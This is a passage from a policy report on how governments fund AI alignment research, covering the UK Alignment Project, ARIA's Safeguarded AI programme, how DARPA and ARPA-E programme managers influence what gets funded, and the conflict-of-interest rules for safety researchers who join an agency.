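The institute describes three of the winning projects in detail. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI system that judges evidence instead of pursuing goals. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Physicists at Stanford are trying to make the results of training more predictable. These examples show that researchers at leading American universities will accept a foreign government's money for alignment research, though they don't show how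 the money was divided between nonprofits and universities. A call for AI engineers may also have missed the economists.

Applying to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project was much easier than bidding for a DARPA contract. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* gave applicants six weeks to write up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the results they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, and a researcher from the institute helped each of them for four weeks. A separate panel then judged the proposals.

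The process wasn't especially fast, however. The institute had hoped to decide by 19 November 2025 but announced the winners on 20 February 2026, 205 days after the launch. That is only 20 days less than the 225 in the earlier example of a nonprofit applying to DARPA. Grantees are also paid monthly in arrears, except in special cases, so a small nonprofit would have the same problem as under many American awards of having to spend money before receiving it.

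Projects that the UK AI Security Institute funded directly were supposed to last 4 to 6 months, and those with money from the wider coalition 6 to 24 months, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). The shortest were to last a third as long as an AI Forge project.

Frontier labs take part mainly as funders. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon support the project, and Amazon provides computing. This brings in money and computing from companies that might never bid for a research award, but it creates a conflict of interest. Each funder may score proposals by its own criteria, so a company could favour research that helps its products or avoids embarrassing it. Bengio is also one of the project's expert advisers. The advisers guide its research focus, and separate reviewers assessed the proposals, so his role isn't evidence that LawZero had an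 advantage. An American agency would still want him to disclose the role.

Each grantee's funding agreement sets the terms on ownership and publication, and the funding partners impose extra conditions on companies. Although the money was civilian, an applicant at a webinar in August 2025 still asked whether papers would need approval, partly because several funders seemed to be involved. A researcher who avoids DARPA to publish freely should therefore read a civilian funder's terms just as carefully.

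The UK government announced in February 2026 that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. By August the project's home page, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run more academic grant programmes. Those might be less open to nonprofits and companies than the first round was.

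### ARIA and Safeguarded AI

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body, borrowed much of its model from DARPA, including giving individual programme directors a lot of control. It supports the Alignment Project. Its own programme, Safeguarded AI, had an initial budget of £59 million, more than twice the Alignment Project's fund.

The programme looks for ways to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do, for example when it helps to run an electricity grid. One group of researchers develops the mathematics for describing the system's surroundings and stating what counts as safe. The original plan also included training AI systems to propose actions along with proofs that those actions met the safety conditions. Early theory grants went largely to academic teams in fields that few American defence programmes would associate with AI safety, such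 as category theory.

ARIA's original plan also set aside £18 million for a single organisation to lead the machine learning work. An award of that size could pay for a permanent research team, which a series of £450,000 grants could not. ARIA planned to build up an organisation, while the Alignment Project attracted many people with small grants. ARIA's plan would also have made much of its programme depend on one recipient, whereas DARPA usually funds several competing teams.

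### How far does the British comparison hold?

The 800 applications to the Alignment Project are good evidence that many researchers want public money for alignment work, but weak evidence that the same people would refuse defence money. The project had a civilian funder and a short initial form, accepted people from any country, and defined alignment broadly enough to include economics and cognitive science. Any of these differences from an American defence programme could explain the large response.

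Even a comparison with AI Forge's nearly 130 responses would be misleading, since those came one per university and weren't applications for money.

A fairer test would change one thing at a time. The NSF, for instance, could offer AI Forge's research problems, budget and licensing rules through a purely civilian call. If many more academics applied, it would probably be because the military sponsors were gone. If the NSF then let nonprofits lead and many applied, their obstacle would probably have been eligibility.

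Until somebody runs such a test, an agency can at least choose a funding route that addresses the obstacle it knows about. The table compares the routes for a typical alignment project, though individual agreements will differ.

| Route | Paperwork | Cash before payment | Ownership and publication | Nationality and security | Access to closed models | Objection to defence money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
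| Subaward | Prime handles much of it | Often still needed | Prime's terms may pass down | Most rules still apply | No help, unless a lab joins | Remains if the funder is military |
| Other transaction agreement | Less accounting, more negotiation | Depends on the payment schedule | Negotiable | Most rules still apply | Only if a lab agrees | Remains if the funder is military |
| NSF X-Lab | Short first proposal, then detailed plans | Needed between milestones | Team owns its results; other terms negotiable | Bars four nationalities from senior roles | Only if a lab agrees | Mostly removed |
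| Prize | Light | Needed for the whole entry, unless there is an advance | Winners may have to release their work | Depends on the contest | Labs may donate credits | Remains if the funder is military |
| Unpaid agreement with a lab | No bid or cost accounts | Lab bears its own costs | Negotiable | Clearances needed for classified tests | Strong for the government, little for outsiders | Reduced if a civilian agency runs it |
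| Civilian grant, as in the Alignment Project | Short first form | Usually needed, because payment is in arrears | Depends on the funding agreement | Open to any country after checks | Credits, but not necessarily internals | Mostly removed |

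## Who would manage the programmes, and could they come from the safety community?

The official who runs an alignment programme decides much of what counts as progress and who gets funded. DARPA can legally hire that person from a frontier lab or a safety nonprofit. Jason Matheny, IARPA's director from 2015 to 2018, had earlier worked in the field at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to human survival. Low pay, citizenship rules and shares in AI companies are more likely to prevent such a hire than any rule against outsiders.

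### What a manager decides

*Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) describes DARPA as having roughly 100 programme managers, who oversaw about $3 billion of outside research a year, or around $30 million each. Managers choose their own problems, split them into parts, set the milestones and decide how to test the results. They need approval from an office director and DARPA's director before starting a programme. Their choice of projects also needs approval, and a contracting officer has to sign the agreements.

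IARPA's managers have a similar job. According to IARPA's *A Day in the Life of a PM*, they set the goals, test criteria and milestones, and oversee procurement and finances as well as the science.

Managers exert much of their influence through decisions that need no one else's approval, such as which researchers to visit, whom to invite to a workshop and which groups to introduce to each other. Azoulay and colleagues give the example of Robert Taylor, who managed the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. He gave the work to a team that included the small firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman rather than to Raytheon, because he thought the team was a better "cultural fit". A manager who knew the staff of Transluce or FAR.AI could bring them together with a university in the same way, months before any call for proposals.

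The people above a programme manager also affect what gets funded. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001, wanted research closer to military use. The share of DARPA's money that went to academics fell by half during his time, although the agency's total funding stayed level. A manager who wanted to fund open-ended research on how models form goals would have struggled to persuade him.

### Short terms and long-serving contractors

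DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* describes a two-year term for new managers, with a possible extension to four. IARPA's *Become a PM* lists three to five years. These terms are short for people who must design a programme before they can run it. At ARPA-E, the US energy department's version of DARPA, the design could take up to 18 months of a three-year contract.

Managers therefore often leave before their programmes end, as happened with Explainable AI, GARD and TrojAI. A safety researcher who joined DARPA to start a four-year alignment programme would probably hand it to a successor with different interests, who could drop the parts that seemed least useful to the military. AI Forge's 12-month projects fit a manager's term much better.

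Technical support contractors provide some of the missing continuity. They can track milestones and spending, visit teams and prepare technical advice, which lets one manager follow ten or more projects. A contractor's advertisement on ResumeGeni's *DARPA* page seeks an expert to support DARPA's microelectronics office. The job involves daily contact with a programme manager, and seven years of experience with DARPA programmes is "highly desired". Someone with that experience would know the agency better than almost any manager, which would greatly help a new manager but also give the contractor considerable informal influence.

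### Does it matter who the manager is?

The best evidence comes from ARPA-E. It collects outside reviews of every full proposal but lets its programme directors (its name for managers) disregard them, so researchers can compare the directors' choices with a selection based only on review scores.

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) covers 1,216 proposals from 2009 to 2015. Each proposal had three reviews on average, with scores from 1 to 5. The programme director then recommended which to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agreed.

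One programme, on batteries for electric cars, funded nine of 74 proposals. If scores alone had decided, the nine with the highest averages would have won. Goldstein and Kearney worked out the equivalent cutoff for every programme and looked at 165 finished projects, which had received $393 million. They found that 55% had scored below the cutoff. If directors had picked at random, the figure would have been closer to 69%, the share of all proposals that ARPA-E rejected. The scores clearly had some influence, but about half of the projects were funded because of a director's judgement.

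The directors tended to back proposals that at least one reviewer loved, even if another reviewer gave them a low score. They were also more likely to fund a proposal if reviewers called it "creative", even when its average score was no higher. In interviews, staff said that what a director knew about a reviewer could affect how much weight they gave the review. Someone new to alignment would find this hard, because they would have to know which reviewers score harshly or are writing outside their own subject.

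Low-scoring projects did about as well as high-scoring ones on early results, such as publications, patent applications and private investment. But the estimates are rough. Projects with low average scores were 5.5 percentage points less likely to produce a publication, but the true difference could plausibly range from 20 points less likely to 9 points more likely. Goldstein and Kearney also couldn't see what the rejected proposals would have achieved. The study shows that directors change what an agency funds, but it can't show that they choose better than reviewers, or that one kind of director chooses better than another.

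Directors also affect projects after the award. They must recommend that the head of the agency end projects that fail to meet expectations, according to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017). Goldstein and Kearney's *Know when to fold ‘em* (2020) analysed the agency's internal data and found that staff often changed projects, particularly their timelines, and reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance.

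However, Azoulay and colleagues report that staff extended projects and budgets more often than they cut them, although projects that missed major milestones were much more likely to end early. In the 2024 study, the average finished project grew from 2.2 years to 2.7, and its award from $2.14 million to $2.38 million.

Stopping a project is easier when everybody agrees on what counts as failure. An ARPA-E programme on storing electricity could require a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that this style of management suits a goal such as understanding the brain, because nobody can measure how much of it scientists understand. Understanding a neural network raises the same difficulty. An alignment programme manager would have to devise a meaningful milestone, and a manager with little experience of the field might choose a number that a team could reach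 without learning much about the model.

### How an agency could hire a safety researcher

Under the U.S. Code's *Personnel management authority to attract experts in science, engineering*, DARPA can appoint up to 140 people without going through the ordinary civil service process. The appointments last four years, and sometimes two more. An alignment researcher could apply to be a programme manager by sending DARPA a CV and a proposal for a new programme. The proposal has to answer the Heilmeier questions, named after a former DARPA director, which include what the applicant is trying to do, who would care and how to check for success.

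IARPA uses the same questions. It also recruits outsiders to oversee its programme managers. IARPA's parent organisation, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), has advertised one such post, which was open to outside experts for up to three years, with a possible two-year extension.

DARPA has other ways to bring people in. DARPA's *Management and Program Analyst Job in Arlington, VA* (2025), a job notice for a personnel specialist, mentions a programme for staff from private companies, a fellowship, and loans under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. That law lets agencies borrow people from universities, FFRDCs and some nonprofits for up to two years, usually extendable by two more if both sides agree. Borrowed employees can stay on their original employer's payroll, and the two organisations negotiate who pays. David Gunning, the first manager of Explainable AI, was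 on loan from a national laboratory.

A frontier lab can't lend staff under this law because it is a company. A safety nonprofit might be able to, but the agency would first have to certify it. The nonprofit would qualify only if one of its main functions was providing research, advice or similar services to governments or to universities concerned with public management. METR, which has helped the European AI Office, would have a better case than a group that only publishes papers.

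#### Pay

Congress has made DARPA's pay fairly generous. Until December 2024, the agency could pay only five of its special appointees more than the Vice President's total annual compensation. Now it can pay any of the 140 up to 150% of that amount, or around $435,000 based on the Vice President's official salary of about $290,000. The civil service post in DARPA's 2025 notice paid at most $195,200.

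Frontier labs have advertised salaries above $300,000 for safety researchers, and shares can be worth more than the salary. Suppose a researcher earns a $400,000 salary and another $600,000 a year in shares. She would give up $565,000 a year, or $2.26 million over four years, even if she were paid at DARPA's pay ceiling. Most managers are unlikely to be paid that much.

DARPA can compete much more easily for people at nonprofits and universities. The nonprofit in the earlier budget example paid its researchers $200,000, so moving to DARPA might raise their pay. A donor could not simply make up the difference in pay for a lab researcher who took the job, because a criminal law generally forbids outsiders from supplementing a federal employee's salary for government work.

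#### Citizenship and clearance

DARPA's managers must be US citizens who can get and keep a security clearance, even if all the research they fund is open. A permanent resident could lead an AI Forge project but not manage AI Forge itself. The citizenship requirement rules out many of the foreign researchers in the safety field, including some of its most experienced people. A defence manager who already has a clearance can also start sooner than a lab researcher who has never applied for one.

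### The researcher with unsold shares

Suppose an American alignment researcher leaves a privately owned frontier lab to manage a DARPA programme and still owns $2 million of the lab's shares. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for her to take part in an official matter that would directly and predictably affect her financial interests. Shares owned by her husband and minor children count as hers.

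She can legally keep the shares if she steps aside from matters they affect (recusal). But if recusal would stop her from doing an important part of her job, DARPA can require her to sell them. Recusal would probably soon have that effect in an alignment programme that depends on frontier labs for models and computing.

She might not be able to sell at once, because private companies often restrict who may buy their shares and when. If the lab were listed on the stock market, she could keep up to $15,000 of its shares and still handle an award to it, but private shares have no such allowance. The government can give her a certificate of divestiture, which postpones capital gains tax on a required sale if she gets it before selling and puts the proceeds into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. If nearly all of the $2 million were taxable gain, she could postpone a federal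 bill of up to $476,000.

Selling the shares doesn't remove every restriction. For a year after leaving the lab, she would normally need an ethics official's permission to work on an award involving it, because people might reasonably doubt her impartiality. If the lab gave her a special bonus of more than $10,000 after learning about her new job, the restriction would last for two years from the payment.

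| Decision | While she keeps the shares | In her first year, after selling |
|---|---|---|
| Fund or stop a project at her old lab | No | Only with permission |
| Pick winners in a competition her old lab has entered | No | Only with permission |
| Buy access to her old lab's models for researchers | No | Only with permission |
| Write rules that affect only a few frontier labs | Probably not | Usually yes |
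| Oversee a university project with no link to the lab | Usually yes | Yes |

The second row is the most damaging. She also couldn't judge her old lab's rivals in the same competition, because turning one down would improve the lab's chances. When a director has a conflict over a single proposal, ARPA-E gives the review to a different director, who also takes on the project if it wins. DARPA could do the same, but if her old lab were a partner on half of the bids, she would not really be running the programme.

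A professor on loan faces a version of this problem even if she owns no shares. She is still her university's employee, so the law treats its financial interests as hers, and someone else would have to handle any proposals from the university. The same is true of a person on loan from a safety nonprofit.

After a programme manager leaves DARPA, she may never represent anyone before the government about a particular award she worked on. For awards she was responsible for in her last year but didn't work on, the ban lasts two years. If her salary was above roughly $200,000, she can't lobby DARPA for anyone on any official matter for a year. If she managed a company's contract of more than $10 million, she can't take pay from that company for a year.

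These limits mostly concern dealings with the government, so she could usually return to research at the lab straight away. Before discussing a job there, she would have to step aside from decisions that affected the lab. For someone who wants to do research, the rules on joining the government are therefore a bigger deterrent than the rules on leaving it.

### What five people brought to the job

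Matthew Marge, who manages AI Forge, came from the Army Research Laboratory, where he studied how people and robots talk to each other. That gave him experience of a military laboratory and its users, but he wasn't known for work on alignment. The programme makes up for that by asking frontier labs and government AI officers to help define the problems, and its Governing Council helps choose projects. Safety nonprofits have a minor role, though it isn't clear whether Marge decided this.

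Jeff Alstott, a network scientist, managed TrojAI when IARPA launched it in 2019. He thought hidden backdoors deserved a programme while they were still mainly an academic concern. He later worked on technology policy at the White House and then led a centre at RAND that received money from Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety. He is probably the closest American example of the kind of manager safety researchers would trust. Yet none of TrojAI's four prime contractors was a safety nonprofit. Few existed in 2019, but their absence shows that a sympathetic manager doesn't guarantee that such groups take part.

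Kristopher Reese had taken over the programme by 2024 and managed it until it ended. In SIGNAL Media's *Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves ‘Massive Scientific Impact’*, he credits its teams with more than 150 publications. He also wants a commercial antivirus for AI models and an independent body that could check models before the government buys them. A manager who thinks about buyers can get a method into use outside the laboratory, which a researcher absorbed in the science might neglect.

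David Dalrymple is the clearest case of a funder recruiting from the safety community. Britain's ARIA hired him in 2023, and its Safeguarded AI programme grew out of ideas he had set out in online posts for alignment researchers. He had published on category theory and knew which mathematicians could contribute, which helps explain how the £59 million programme came to fund people whom no ordinary defence call would have reached. Hiring him also meant spending a large sum of public money on one person's view of how to make AI safe, which many alignment researchers consider too ambitious.

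Paul Christiano's appointment to the US AI Safety Institute is the best-known test of how an American agency reacts to someone from the field, though he ran no research programme. He had led alignment work at OpenAI, helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, and founded the nonprofit where METR began. In March 2024 the news site VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over his expected appointment. They reportedly feared that his links to effective altruism, a movement that has put a lot of money into AI safety, would damage the institute's objectivity.

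The Commerce Secretary announced Christiano as the institute's head of AI safety that April. The threats to resign over his appointment are known only from anonymous accounts, and no such resignation seems to have become public. Christiano gave up his seat on the trust that elects some of Anthropic's directors, which removed an obvious conflict of interest.

In August 2024 the institute signed its testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Having a respected former colleague at the institute may have reassured the labs. But both had promised the White House a year earlier that they would accept outside testing, so they might have signed anyway.

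### A safety researcher or an experienced defence manager?

A manager from the safety community would be more likely to notice when a proposal solves an easy version of a problem. Suppose a team offers to detect deception by training a classifier on models that researchers have told to lie. An alignment researcher would ask whether the classifier works on a model that has learned to deceive without being told to, while a manager without that background might accept the proposal because the reported accuracy is high.

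Trust is the other advantage. Lab employees may speak more frankly to someone they have worked with, and a nonprofit that has never considered defence money might at least agree to talk to them. Some of that trust could fade once the person worked for the Department of Defense, particularly after its dispute with Anthropic.

An experienced defence manager knows how to get an agreement signed before the financial year ends, how to defend a budget to a sceptical director, and which naval office might use a monitoring tool. A programme can fail if its manager lacks any of this knowledge. Such a manager is also independent of any particular group of alignment researchers, which is valuable because the field is small, its members often share funders and friends, and they disagree about whether interpretability, formal proof or close monitoring of untrusted models is the most promising approach.

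The ARPA-E evidence strengthens both arguments. If about half of a portfolio depends on the manager's judgement, good judgement and protection against favouritism both matter a lot. DARPA's written reviews, approvals and fixed terms provide some protection. An agency could add more by requiring the manager to fund at least two competing approaches and to explain in writing any award to a former colleague.

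For a programme of basic research on alignment, technical judgement is probably harder to supply than management experience. DARPA already has contracting officers and support contractors who know how to run a programme and can help a newcomer, but it has no comparable staff of alignment experts. Management experience would matter more in a programme that tests AI agents on real military systems. The manager would spend much of the time dealing with commanders, test ranges and classified data, and somebody who had done it before would have a clear advantage.

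### Sharing the job

An agency could also pair a defence manager, who would hold the formal authority, with a technical deputy from the safety community, who would help write the call, design the tests and interpret the results. This works only if the manager listens, because a deputy who spots a meaningless milestone but can't get it changed would add little except credibility.

ARIA divided the work differently by making Yoshua Bengio scientific director of Safeguarded AI in 2024, which gave Dalrymple a senior colleague to challenge the programme's direction. A DARPA manager could similarly ask a few outside researchers from rival schools of thought to advise on the same plan. Section 208 also covers advisers with government appointments, so one who held $2 million of a lab's shares would face much the same problem as a manager, though for fewer decisions.

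Because of DARPA's conflict rule, a personal appointment or a temporary assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act would usually be safer than a support contract for an adviser from a nonprofit. The adviser would still have to take no part in the nonprofit's own bids.

Fellowships bring people into government earlier in their careers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists in federal agencies, usually for a year at first. The Horizon Institute for Public Service does the same for specialists in AI and other emerging technologies. DARPA's own Innovation Fellowship takes early-career researchers for two years and lets them manage small exploratory projects. An alignment researcher who had completed one of these fellowships would know how an agency works and be a more plausible candidate for programme manager.

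Horizon has taken money from Open Philanthropy, and critics have objected that this gives one funder's view of AI too much influence in Washington. An agency that hosts such fellows should disclose who pays them and draw its advisers from more than one source. Fellows also have little authority and soon leave. AI Forge has a new call about every six months, so a fellow who stayed for a year could expect to see two rounds of proposals but would leave before most projects from the second had finished.
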